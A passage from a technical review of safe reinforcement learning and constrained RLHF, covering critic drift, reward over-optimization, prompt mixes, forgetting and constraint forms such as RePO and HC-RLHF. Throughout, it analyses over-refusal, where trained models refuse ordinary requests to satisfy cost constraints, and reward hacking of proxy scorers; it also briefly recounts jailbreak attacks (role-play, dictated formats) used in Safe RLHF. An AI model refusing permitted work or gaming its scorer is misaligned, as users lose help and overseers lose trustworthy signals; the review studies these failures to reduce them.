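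Later work confirms that early losses are common without a safety constraint. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) describes a steep initial drop on similar tasks, then a recovery to above the starting level after a million steps. But in *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026), some losses remained after a million online steps. One type of policy fell from 97.3% to 33.3% success on a puzzle task, and from 96.0% to 74.7% on another task. The same type improved from 34.7% to 94.7% on a maze, so its average over ten tasks rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.9%.

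Correcting the critic may not be enough to prevent a collapse. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned robot policies without access to the offline data. Penalizing changes in the critic slowed its drift, but the policies still collapsed. This is consistent with Marvel's results, because a penalty that keeps a critic near its starting point can't fix one that starts out wrong. Collecting data with the pretrained policy before the first update didn't reliably prevent collapse either, although *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends it to keep early updates from overwriting useful behavior. A temporary KL penalty toward the pretrained policy worked much better.

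Cho and colleagues also found that keeping the offline method's pessimism at full strength often reduced final performance, even without a cost limit. Some of the slow learning that seems to come from the constraint therefore comes from offline training. A safety constraint adds a second critic, whose estimates can be wrong, and a multiplier that magnifies those errors.

The policy's own training loss can also destroy pretrained behavior. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that keep training a model to imitate recorded behavior. Once the recordings are no longer available, the model imitates the robot's recent actions and quickly forgets what it learned in pretraining. The actions become less varied, so the critic is also exposed to fewer alternatives. Freezing the imitation model avoided this and substantially improved fine-tuning.

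### Replacing or bypassing the inherited critics

Several recent studies suggest discarding the inherited reward critic. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, compared pretrained and randomly initialized critics on six robot-arm tasks, using the same pretrained policy in each case. The pretrained critic brought little or no benefit and sometimes slowed learning. They explain that it estimates the value of actions under the pretrained policy, but fine-tuning needs their value under the improved policy. Marvel's pre-alignment has the same limitation, because its estimates suit the first update but become outdated as the policy changes.

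Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, kept the pretrained policy and warmed up a new critic on the offline data for only 0.5% of training. The new critic matched or beat the inherited one on most tasks. On one puzzle task, the same algorithm reached a success rate of about 70% with the new critic, compared with less than 40% with an inherited one.

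These results seem to conflict with Marvel's, where critics trained from random weights led to a return of 1.2, but the conditions were very different. Marvel gave its new critics a limited number of pre-alignment steps, followed by a short online run. Li and colleagues kept the offline data available throughout, and most of their algorithms also kept the policy close to a model of the recorded behavior, so a poor critic could do less harm. Neither of the studies that favored new critics included a cost limit, so a developer with a safety constraint should test a new cost critic carefully before using it to update the policy.

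Another approach is to freeze the pretrained policy and train a second one. *FOSP* (2024) does this but transfers the critics. *RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with new critics as well as a new policy. Early in training, it compares the predicted remaining cost of each policy's action with what is left of the cost limit for that attempt. Suppose the limit is 30 and the robot has already used 22, leaving 8. If the frozen policy's action is predicted to add 10 and the new policy's action 6, the robot takes the new policy's action. The frozen policy's influence gradually declines and ends after 40% of training.

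Yu and colleagues report that their method achieved higher return and success than direct fine-tuning and five other methods on four tasks with two robot hands, with costs close to the limit. They did not compare it with Marvel. Freezing the policy preserves its skills, but the new policy has to learn them again.

An inherited safety estimate can work well if its training data include real failures. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict failures a few steps ahead from recordings that included failures. They also trained a recovery policy on examples of avoiding or escaping near-failures. Both stayed fixed while the main policy learned on a real robot arm, and the recovery policy took over whenever the predicted risk was too high. This cut failures that needed human help by 73.1% and improved task performance by 11.3% on average. Because the method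 intervenes only when predicted risk is high, a false alarm briefly interrupts the robot rather than adding to a penalty applied in every state.

### What carries over to language models

Language models learn from text in pretraining, so they don't inherit a critic that predicts high costs for unfamiliar actions. PPO usually starts with a new critic that has not yet learned to predict the current scorers' scores. The most similar risk for language models is that this poorly trained critic misdirects the first updates. A developer can reduce this risk by training the critic on responses from the frozen starting model before changing the policy.

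Checking that critic is also easier than checking a robot's, because scoring one finished response gives its actual reward and cost. The developer can sample several responses to each prompt and compare the critic's ranking with the measured ranking. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids the weakness in Marvel's test, which mixed different states. The KL penalty also limits how far a bad critic can move the model.

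The multiplier problem carries over more directly, because a new cost model may score responses on a different scale. A developer who retrains the cost model, or resumes safety training on a different model, should re-estimate the multiplier from sampled responses and clear any PID integral. Otherwise the first updates may penalize the new model for violations that occurred only with the old one.

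## Prompts and responses outside the training distribution

Even with an accurate cost model and a well-chosen multiplier, a model can refuse requests for recipes or write worse code after safety training. Training and testing both use limited samples, and the model's behavior can change on prompts and responses that neither sample covers. During training, the policy may start writing responses unlike those used to train the cost model. The training prompts may also differ from what people ordinarily ask. After release, the users or the setting may change while the model's weights stay the same.

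### Responses the cost model has never seen

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes *over-optimization* as drift into responses unlike the scorer's training data, where scores keep rising but real quality does not. A scorer can look reliable before this happens. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on a framework in which a score can correlate well with the true objective on everything the reference policy does, yet differ from it without limit on everything else.

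The closed-form solution shows why distance from the reference policy makes this worse. Suppose each cost score equals the true cost plus a bell-shaped random error with standard deviation $s$, unrelated to the reward or the true cost. The exact solution favors responses with low scores, so it also favors responses with negative errors. Among the responses that the new policy gives, the average error becomes

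$$-\frac{\lambda s^2}{\beta}.$$

With a multiplier of 2, a KL weight of 0.1 and an error of 0.1, the measured cost is too low by 0.2 on average. If the error grows to 0.3 on unfamiliar responses, the measured cost is too low by 1.8. A policy could then appear to meet the threshold while its true cost was well above it. Raising the multiplier or lowering the KL weight moves the policy farther from the reference model and widens the gap between measured and true cost.

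When the cost model scores an unfamiliar but useful answer too high, the policy loses competence because it stops giving that answer. Later samples then contain few examples that could correct the score.

### Penalizing text outside the scorer's data

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the policy's responses within the reward model's training distribution. They trained the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its training text. A token is *supported* if the reward model assigns it a positive probability given the preceding tokens. Because a network's predicted probabilities are never exactly zero, the method needs a small cutoff in practice.

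During reinforcement learning, the critic normally learns to predict the expected future reward after each token. The new method sets the critic's target to the lowest possible value for unsupported tokens and leaves it unchanged for supported ones. In theory, the policy then keeps improving until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

The team tested the method with an eight-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label 30,000 examples, trained three smaller proxy models (0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters) on those labels, and then trained Alpaca-7B against each proxy. The researchers paired Alpaca's new responses with its original ones. The proxies agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs whose responses contained only supported tokens, but on only 58.10% of pairs with unsupported tokens. Since guessing would give 50%, the proxies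 lost more than two-thirds of their advantage over chance.

Most of the five alternative methods over-optimized, and as they did, unsupported tokens became much more common. Behavior-supported training kept such tokens rare and reached the highest gold score. It also continued to improve at distances from the starting model where training with a KL penalty had already begun to fail.

One of the alternatives was a constrained method that used a multiplier to hold the proxy score near a threshold. The proxy score stayed there, but the gold score kept changing. A constraint on measured cost could fail in the same way, because the measured cost could stay steady while actual harm or helpfulness gets worse.

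Dai, Chen and colleagues left training with several scorers for future work, and there seems to be no published test of the method on a cost model. Such a test should include tasks unrelated to safety. If the cost model's data contain no Python or French, correct responses in either will contain unsupported tokens, and the method could suppress them. Offline robot training has a similar problem when it assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions.

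Using several cost models and taking the highest score carries the same risk. Suppose four models give the same score to a standard refusal, but their scores for an unusual helpful answer have independent errors of 0.3. The highest score for that answer will be about 0.31 too high on average. At a multiplier of 2 and a KL weight of 0.1, this cuts the odds of the helpful answer by a factor of nearly 500. The method also offers little protection against errors that all the models share.

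Liu, Sun and Zheng instead train against the worst reward function that still has a given correlation with the proxy. This amounts to penalizing distance from the reference policy, with a relative weight of $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$ for a correlation of $r$. The weight is 0.48 at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.73 at 0.5, so the policy stays closer to the reference policy when the proxy is less reliable. The method had better worst-case results than an earlier one in five control environments, but the experiments didn't include a cost model.

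### New labels in each round of Safe RLHF

The most direct remedy for drifting responses is to label them. At the start of each of the three rounds of Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix of training prompts. The mix included prompts unrelated to safety, safety prompts the model already handled well, safety prompts it still handled badly and, from the second round on, prompts from their own attacks. The newest model answered the prompts at four levels of randomness, and crowdworkers labeled the answers to train the next reward and cost models.

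The attacks became necessary because the model had learned to handle most of the public safety prompts. Some successful attacks asked the model to play a role or dictated the format of its answer. In another case, Beaver-v1 refused to name the ideal murder weapon but discussed knives and guns while refusing. A cost model trained only on the first round's responses might not have recognized this mixture of refusal and discussion of weapons.

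The team also trained a single cost model on balanced data from all three rounds. It ranked 70.44% of pairs correctly, slightly fewer than each round's own model did. The test sets differed, so this is only weak evidence that a cost model works best on responses from its own round.

In this procedure, only the newest model supplied responses. If one round had suppressed a useful kind of answer, crowdworkers in the next round would rarely have seen it, and the new cost model would have had little chance to learn that such answers were safe. Also labeling some responses from the original starting model would address this problem.

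Developers can use the same labels to detect the drift. They can collect responses to one set of prompts from both the starting model and the current checkpoint, have people judge them, and compare the cost model's accuracy on each model's responses. If it is much less accurate on the current checkpoint's responses, the policy has moved outside the range where the cost model is reliable, and the developers should retrain the cost model before continuing.

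### One multiplier for every kind of prompt

Training prompts can cause damage even when every score is correct. The objective restated in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* averages both the cost and the KL divergence over the training prompts. If a share $p_g$ of those prompts belongs to group $g$, then

$$J_C=\sum_g p_g\,J_C^{(g)},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\sum_g p_g\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{(g)}.$$

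A group with a share of zero adds nothing to either sum. If no training prompt is in French, the model can lose its ability to respond in French without any change in the measured cost or the KL penalty. Safe RLHF also kept training on Alpaca's instruction data, which gave some extra protection, but only for the kinds of prompts in that dataset.

The mix also determines how hard the constraint pushes. Suppose the model's responses to harmful prompts have an average cost of +3, its responses to ordinary prompts have an average cost of −3, the threshold is 0 and the multiplier starts at zero:

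| Harmful share of the batch | Average cost | Single multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.8 | Stays at zero |
| 50% | 0 | Stays at zero |
| 80% | 1.8 | Rises |

The model behaves identically in all three rows. With an even mix of harmful and ordinary prompts, the constraint does nothing about the harmful answers, because the ordinary prompts offset them. When 80% of the prompts are harmful, the multiplier rises, and it applies to the ordinary prompts too.

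To meet the threshold in the last row without changing its answers to ordinary requests, the model would have to lower its average cost on harmful prompts from 3 to 0.75. But if refusing an ordinary request scores −5, refusing all of them would lower the overall average by 0.4, more than a fifth of the reduction needed. These refusals would help satisfy the constraint without making anyone safer.

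Counting refusals in the training batch can hide how often a model wrongly refuses ordinary prompts. Suppose a model refuses every harmful prompt and 10% of ordinary ones. In a batch that is 80% harmful, only about 2% of its refusals are mistakes. If 1% of real requests are harmful, about 91% of its refusals are mistakes. This is another reason to track refusals on a fixed set of safe prompts.

Separate constraints remove the offsetting. Each group gets its own threshold and multiplier:

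$$\lambda_g\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\lambda_g+\alpha\,(J_C^{(g)}-d_g)\big\}.$$

In the example, the multiplier for harmful prompts now responds to a violation of 3, regardless of the mix of harmful and ordinary prompts. The multiplier for ordinary prompts stays at zero, so the cost model's small preferences among ordinary answers have no effect. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) cites work that has already extended Safe RLHF's objective to several costs and to separate categories of unsafe content.

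The developer has to sort the prompts into groups, and the ordinary group still needs a limit because some harmful requests will look ordinary. Each group also needs enough samples. If costs have a standard deviation of 3, an average over eight responses has a standard error of about 1.1, so random variation could raise the group's multiplier.

### Which ordinary prompts to add

A refusal habit can spread through shared weights even with separate multipliers. Including ordinary prompts in the batch can prevent this if the model earns reward for answering them. Most of the evidence on how many ordinary prompts are needed comes from supervised training on example refusals, which uses no multiplier.

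*Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) fine-tuned five models on refusals alone. Three of them refused more than 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth training step, and the other two did so by the thirtieth. Adding helpful examples lowered the refusal rate on harmless prompts to between 14.0% and 22.6% at the selected checkpoints, where the models still refused about 90% to 93% of harmful prompts. The best mix of refusals and helpful examples differed from model to model.

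In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a Brazilian-Portuguese model's over-refusal nearly doubled when the share of general data fell from about 49% to 10.6%. The number of refusal examples also rose sharply, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the general data's share. Safety training may not need many refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier evidence that if about 5% of the examples are refusals, that is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

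The kind of harmless prompt used in training matters more than the number. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared about 22,000 general examples from the Alpaca dataset with 248 harmless prompts built around cues taken from the harmful training data. Models trained with the Alpaca examples still refused many harmless requests. Ordinary questions about cooking, for example, don't show a model that "kill" is harmless in a question about a computer process. Models trained with the 248 matched prompts refused far fewer harmless requests and had a better overall balance between safety and answering such requests.

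Recent practice in reinforcement learning combines both ideas. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes safety training data with one harmless prompt for every five harmful ones. This data made up only 5% of the overall mixture, so prompts marked as harmful were about 4% of the total. In early experiments with the same data and recipe, enlarging the model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters cut over-refusal by 48.7% in relative terms, but the model handled harmful requests 3.1% less well. Some over-refusal may therefore occur because small models have difficulty telling similar prompts apart.

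### Why training on the model's own responses forgets less

The KL penalty does not cover prompts outside the batch, but reinforcement learning often does little damage to the model's behavior on those prompts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on fixed answers, using a three-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot model fine-tuned on picking up a can. For the same improvement on the new task, supervised training erased far more of the model's earlier abilities, even though the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

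Their explanation is that *on-policy* training, which uses responses sampled from the current model, can only reinforce what the model already sometimes does. If many answers are equally good, this training tends to favor those closest to the starting model. Training on fixed answers from another source can pull the model toward a style that is far from its original one but no more correct.

In a small image task with many correct solutions, the KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. In language models, it accounted for 71%. Supervised training on the correct answers closest to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that distance from the starting model matters more than the algorithm.

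*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the main result on other tasks. The table gives changes in percentage points. "Loss elsewhere" is the average drop on tasks other than the one trained on, including mathematics and two safety tests, so a negative value is an improvement.

| Model and training task | Supervised: gain | Loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | Loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
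| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Supervised training also caused little forgetting if the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Answers generated only once, by the starting model, were not enough to keep forgetting low.

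The two teams disagree about the role of KL divergence. In Chen, Razin and colleagues' experiments, it did not always predict forgetting. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) likewise finds that divergence alone doesn't fully predict forgetting. In its experiments, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's internal circuits but learned the new task more slowly. For robots, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that on-policy training prevented forgetting only when combined with a large pretrained model and low-rank updates, which restrict how the weights can change.

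### When the constraint forces a large move

These experiments rewarded correct answers, and a safety constraint may require a much larger change. On-policy training may find the safe policy nearest to the starting model, but even that policy can differ greatly from it. If the starting model answers a prompt safely with probability $q$, eliminating harmful answers requires a KL divergence of at least $-\ln q$. This minimum is 0.9 nats if 40% of the model's answers are safe, and 4.6 nats if only 1% are.

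A simulation by Chen, Razin and colleagues suggests that the advantage of on-policy training can reverse. They represented a policy as one or two bell curves and moved it toward a new target. When the policy had two curves, on-policy training shifted one and left the other nearly intact, but when it had only one, on-policy training lost slightly more of the old behavior than supervised training did (0.70 compared with 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1). A model with only one way of responding to a type of prompt might behave similarly, though bell curves are a very rough stand-in for a language model.

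No published experiment appears to have measured forgetting while varying the multiplier. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from on-policy training on a fixed set of prompts. With each mathematics problem scored at its best checkpoint, an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's success rate rose by an average of 28.2 points, but 17.5 of those points were lost by the end of training. The trained models also solved fewer mathematics and programming problems within 64 attempts than they had before training.

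The researchers trace part of this loss to the order of the data. As the policy changes, so do the responses it learns from. When the researchers trained new copies of the models on successful responses from such runs, the copies forgot more with the responses in their original order than with the same responses shuffled.

Larger updates made the problem worse. On mathematics, training collapsed at the two highest learning rates. Replaying earlier successes reliably prevented the collapse, but a KL penalty did not. A high multiplier could cause a similar collapse by making helpful answers too rare to reinforce, particularly if the code doesn't divide the combined signal by $1+\lambda$. On-policy training is therefore a good default, but it doesn't make a high multiplier safe.

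The usual KL penalty may also understate a large change in the policy. It averages over the new policy's responses, while Shenfeld and colleagues got their best predictions from the reverse divergence, which averages over the starting model's. In the three-response example, raising the multiplier from 1.85 to 10 increases the usual divergence only from 0.74 to 0.96, but increases the reverse divergence from 1.2 to 10.9. Most of that increase comes from eliminating the harmful answer, so it isn't a loss of competence, but a similar increase on ordinary prompts would be a warning. A developer can save the starting model's responses to a few hundred such prompts and track how probable they remain at each checkpoint.

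### Changes after release

After deployment, the multiplier no longer adjusts to new constraint violations. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines this problem with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms in a diabetes simulation. An algorithm can satisfy its constraints on its training patients and still be unsafe for patients with a different physiology. Similarly, a household robot may become unsafe when the lighting changes.

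Stricter guarantees don't necessarily help. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces Safe RLHF's average constraint with one that should hold with high probability. But the evidence that it holds comes from sampled prompts, so the guarantee applies only while users send prompts of the same kind.

Training can prepare a model for some distribution shifts. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) presents a method for training models to perform well across a range of shifts, not only on the original data. Applied to a cost constraint, this method would give extra weight to the prompts with the highest costs, much as raising the share of harmful examples in the batch would. It could therefore make the model safer under attack but also more likely to refuse ordinary requests.

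The diabetes study also tests a *shield*, a separate check that predicts unsafe outcomes while the system runs. Like the recovery policy in the robot-arm experiment, it acts without changing the main policy's weights, so it can respond to new conditions after release. The developer still needs to sample real use regularly and have people label both harmful answers and mistaken refusals. If the mistakes cluster in a new kind of request, the developer should add those requests to the next training batch and their responses to the cost model's data.

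## Choosing the form of the harm constraint

Better prompts and fresh labels reduce a cost model's errors but don't eliminate them. The damage from the remaining errors depends partly on the form of the constraint. All the common forms discourage harmful responses, but they differ in how much pressure they put on responses that are already safe, and this pressure can turn a small scoring error into a refusal.

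### Safety compensation

Safe RLHF limits the average cost, $\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le d$. Reducing a response's cost from −1 to −2 therefore lowers the average as much as reducing it from 1 to 0, although only the second change removes any harm.

When a constraint limits only the average cost, very safe responses can offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a threshold of zero even though half of its responses are harmful.

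Compensation can also reduce the number of useful answers, because the model can offset harmful answers by refusing ordinary requests, as in the earlier batch that was 80% harmful.

Peng and colleagues looked for the effect in real training runs, using prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero even though nearly half of its responses were harmful. After training with Safe RLHF, about a third of the responses in each batch were still harmful, compared with only a few out of 128 with the team's own method.

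### Rectified cost

That method, called RePO, sets every negative cost to zero before averaging:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\max\{C(x,y),0\}\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

If two responses both score zero or below, neither is penalized. Their relative odds then depend only on their rewards and the reference policy, however large the multiplier is.

Rectifying the costs removes the error in the three-response example, where the cost model gave the safe helpful answer −0.2 instead of −1, because both that score and the refusal's −1 become zero. A limit of 0.05 on the rectified average allows a harmful answer 5% of the time, and the multiplier settles at about 3.7. The resulting policy gives 5% harmful answers, 83% helpful answers and 12% refusals, the same as with correct scores, whereas the ordinary average constraint produced 88% refusals.

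Rectifying doesn't help if the cost model scores a safe answer above zero. If the helpful answer scores 0.2, the rectified average stays within the 0.05 limit only when helpful answers make up at most a quarter of the responses, even if no responses are harmful. The multiplier rises to about 15, and refusals reach 75%.

No finite multiplier can meet a limit of exactly zero, because the exact solution always leaves a few harmful answers. The multiplier therefore keeps rising. The rise does no damage if every safe answer scores zero or below, and in the example refusals then never exceed 13%. But if the helpful answer scores 0.2, refusals reach 98% by the time the multiplier is 30.

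Peng and colleagues use a limit of zero but cap the multiplier at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama 3.2 3B. The multiplier for Alpaca-7B would reach its cap in fewer than 23 updates if the cost stayed at its starting value.

RePO limits the side effects by splitting each batch by cost score, training on reward alone for responses that score as safe, and combining reward and cost only for the rest. At a multiplier of 15, Safe RLHF gives reward about 6% of the weight on every response, while RePO keeps reward at full weight on the safe ones. On flagged responses, however, RePO's Alpaca settings scale the reward term by 0.1, so cost outweighs reward by 150 to 1 when the multiplier reaches its cap of 15. A high reward therefore does little to protect a useful answer that the cost model wrongly flags.

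The main experiment compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method based on direct preference optimization:

| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
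| Llama 3.2 3B | Instruction tuning | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO was the safest method for both models and the only one that improved reward and safety for both without leaving nearly half of the responses harmful. However, the reward and cost scores come from the same models that guided training. GPT-4o also compared the answers directly, but its instructions were to put harmlessness first, so its choices don't measure helpfulness alone.

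Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification itself, but other settings also differed. For Alpaca-7B, they used the released Beaver-v1 model as the Safe RLHF result. For Llama, they trained both the RePO and Safe RLHF models, but RePO's learning rate was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's.

RePO reached the lowest average cost, even though it gives no credit for costs below zero. This is probably because most of the test prompts invite harm, and the refusals that replace harmful answers score far below zero. The experiment included no harmless prompts that look dangerous and no tests of general ability, so it can't show whether RePO also increased refusals of ordinary requests.

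### A fixed penalty on the average

Pandit and colleagues rectify the average instead of each response. Besides its new cost model, their CS-RLHF method replaces the adaptive multiplier with a penalty of fixed strength:

$$\max_\pi\;J_R(\pi)-\lambda\max\{J_C(\pi)-d,\,0\}.$$

While the average cost exceeds the limit, the penalty applies to every response, including the safe ones. The penalty disappears as soon as the average meets the limit, so earlier violations can't keep the multiplier high.

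Safe responses can still offset harmful ones. If two responses have costs of −10 and 5 and the limit is zero, the average cost is −2.5, so the penalty is zero. Under RePO, the average violation would be 2.5, because the safe response counts as zero rather than −10.

The fixed penalty doesn't correct scoring errors either. In the ideal case of a KL penalty and an optimizer that can set probabilities directly, the problem is convex, and any fixed penalty at or above the optimal multiplier has the same solution as the ordinary average constraint. The optimal multiplier in the mis-scored example is about 4.8, so a fixed penalty of 20 changes the course of training but still ends with 88% refusals.

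Pandit and colleagues offer a different guarantee. Their theorem says that if rewards never exceed $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ whenever

$$\lambda\ge\frac{R_{\max}}{\epsilon}.$$

The proof assumes that the best feasible policy has a non-negative expected reward, but the theorem doesn't state this assumption. If rewards can be negative, the same argument requires a penalty twice as large.

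The experiments are far from meeting this condition. The listed settings clip scores at 50 and use a penalty of 20, which guarantees a violation of at most 2.5, or 5 without the hidden assumption. Neither bound rules anything out, because the classifier's output lies between 0 and 1. A tolerance of 0.05 would require a penalty of at least 1,000, and a penalty of 30 already pushed many safe responses to low rewards. The convex argument better explains why a moderate penalty can work, though it applies only approximately to a neural network.

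The listed limits, −0.4 and −0.5, are also puzzling because a cost between 0 and 1 can never meet them. If the classifier runs used these values, the penalty never switched off, and the method was the same as training on $R-20C$ throughout.

The results are still strong. The table compares the adaptive multiplier with the fixed penalty, using the same cost model in each row. Human reviewers judged the responses.

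| Cost model and prompts | Adaptive: safe | Adaptive: safe and helpful | Fixed: safe | Fixed: safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, team's own prompts | 64.0% | 59.2% | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| Safe RLHF, JailbreakBench | 57.0% | 47.0% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Classifier, team's own prompts | 75.3% | 65.6% | 93.6% | 90.3% |
| Classifier, JailbreakBench | 71.0% | 64.5% | 91.5% | 85.5% |

The fixed penalty made the model safer in all four rows and reduced the share of safe but unhelpful responses in three. The largest gains came with the classifier, where the penalty may have always been active. If it was, those gains are evidence for a well-chosen fixed weight rather than for a penalty that switches off.

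Reviewers compared the two methods' answers to 1,172 prompts and found the full method's answer more helpful 602 times and Safe RLHF's more helpful 503 times. On the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, they counted 225 correct non-refusals for the full method and 221 for Safe RLHF. This suggests the extra safety didn't come from refusing more safe requests, although a polite refusal may have counted as correct because the paper's formula counts safe responses.

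A developer can also apply a limit to each response without changing the model's weights. Pandit and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for any harm above the limit. With their trained model, 73 of 80 selected responses were both safe and helpful, compared with 44 for Safe RLHF's model. Developers could use the same method on the original pretrained model, which would take more computation per request but couldn't cause forgetting.

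### A margin for uncertainty

The average cost on a sample of prompts may be lower than the true average. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, HC-RLHF, therefore adds a margin during training:

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[C]+K\,\hat{S}[C]\le\tau.$$

Here $\hat{S}[C]$ is the standard deviation of the costs, $\tau$ is the threshold, and $K$ depends on the sample sizes and the desired confidence. With 90% confidence, a batch of 64 and a test set of 4,000, the paper's formula gives a $K$ of about 0.69.

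After training, the method estimates the average cost on held-out prompts and uses Student's t-test to compute an upper bound on it. If the bound is above the threshold, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model, and the developer can keep the earlier model. This test doesn't change the weights, so any pressure on safe behavior comes from the training constraint.

Differentiating that constraint shows how strongly it pushes on a response with cost $C$:

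$$\lambda\Big(1+K\,\frac{C-\mu}{S}\Big),$$

where $\mu$ and $S$ are the current mean and standard deviation. A response at the mean gets the full multiplier. One that is one standard deviation safer gets about 31% of it, and one that is equally far on the harmful side gets 169%. Becoming even safer than the safest responses is therefore less rewarding than under an ordinary average constraint.

The margin in the training constraint reduces safety compensation, but the final test doesn't. If half of a model's responses have a cost of −10 and half have a cost of 5, the mean is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. The training constraint then has a value of about 2.7, which violates a threshold of zero. In the final test on 4,000 prompts, the upper bound on the mean is about −2.35, so the same model passes.

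In the mis-scored example, the margin makes the over-refusal worse because the difference between −0.2 and −1 adds to the spread as well as the average. Meeting a threshold of −0.9 limits helpful answers to about 2% of responses, compared with 12.5% under the average constraint.

The experiments used three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the constraint. With Llama 3.2 3B, it met all five thresholds tested, with one run at each, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. GPT-4 judged the HC-RLHF model's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30. So the margin didn't make the model less helpful than ordinary constrained training did on those prompts, but the study didn't test general abilities.

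These thresholds are hard to interpret because the cost model was trained only on rankings, without safety labels to set the zero point of its scores. The guarantee applies to the average score, so it doesn't ensure that any particular share of responses will be safe.

### Comparing whole distributions

A constraint can also compare the model's entire distribution of costs with that of a trusted model:

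$$P_\pi(C>t)\le P_{\mathrm{trusted}}(C>t)\quad\text{for every cost level }t.$$

This condition is called *first-order stochastic dominance*. It rules out safety compensation because at $t=0$ it limits how often responses are harmful, regardless of how safe the other responses are.

The condition also covers cost levels below zero, so it can change behavior that is already safe. If refusals have the lowest cost and the trusted model refuses 60% of the time, the new model must refuse at least as often. A developer can avoid this by applying the condition only to levels of zero and above, or by choosing a trusted model that rarely refuses.

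Using the same cost model for both distributions can cancel some of its errors. Suppose the trusted model gives the harmful, helpful and refusing responses in the correct proportions of 5%, 83% and 12%. The wrong score of −0.2 then affects both distributions equally, so the correct policy still meets the constraint. But this requires a trusted model that is already safe and useful, which a developer may not have.

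### Direct preference methods

Direct preference methods avoid reinforcement learning, but several keep the average constraint. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) starts from the same closed-form solution as one-shot dualization. Its method, C-DPO, alternates between training the policy and adjusting the multiplier, rather than computing the multiplier in advance.

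With the multiplier fixed, C-DPO scores the two responses in each existing pair and relabels the pair. The probability of preferring $y_1$ is

$$\sigma\big([r(y_1)-\lambda c(y_1)]-[r(y_2)-\lambda c(y_2)]\big).$$

The policy then trains on the new labels. If its average cost is above the limit, the multiplier rises and the method relabels the pairs again. Two safe responses with different costs still get different combined scores, so the method puts the same pressure on safe behavior as Safe RLHF does.

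Liu and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2 7B on 2,000 prompts, with a cost limit of zero:

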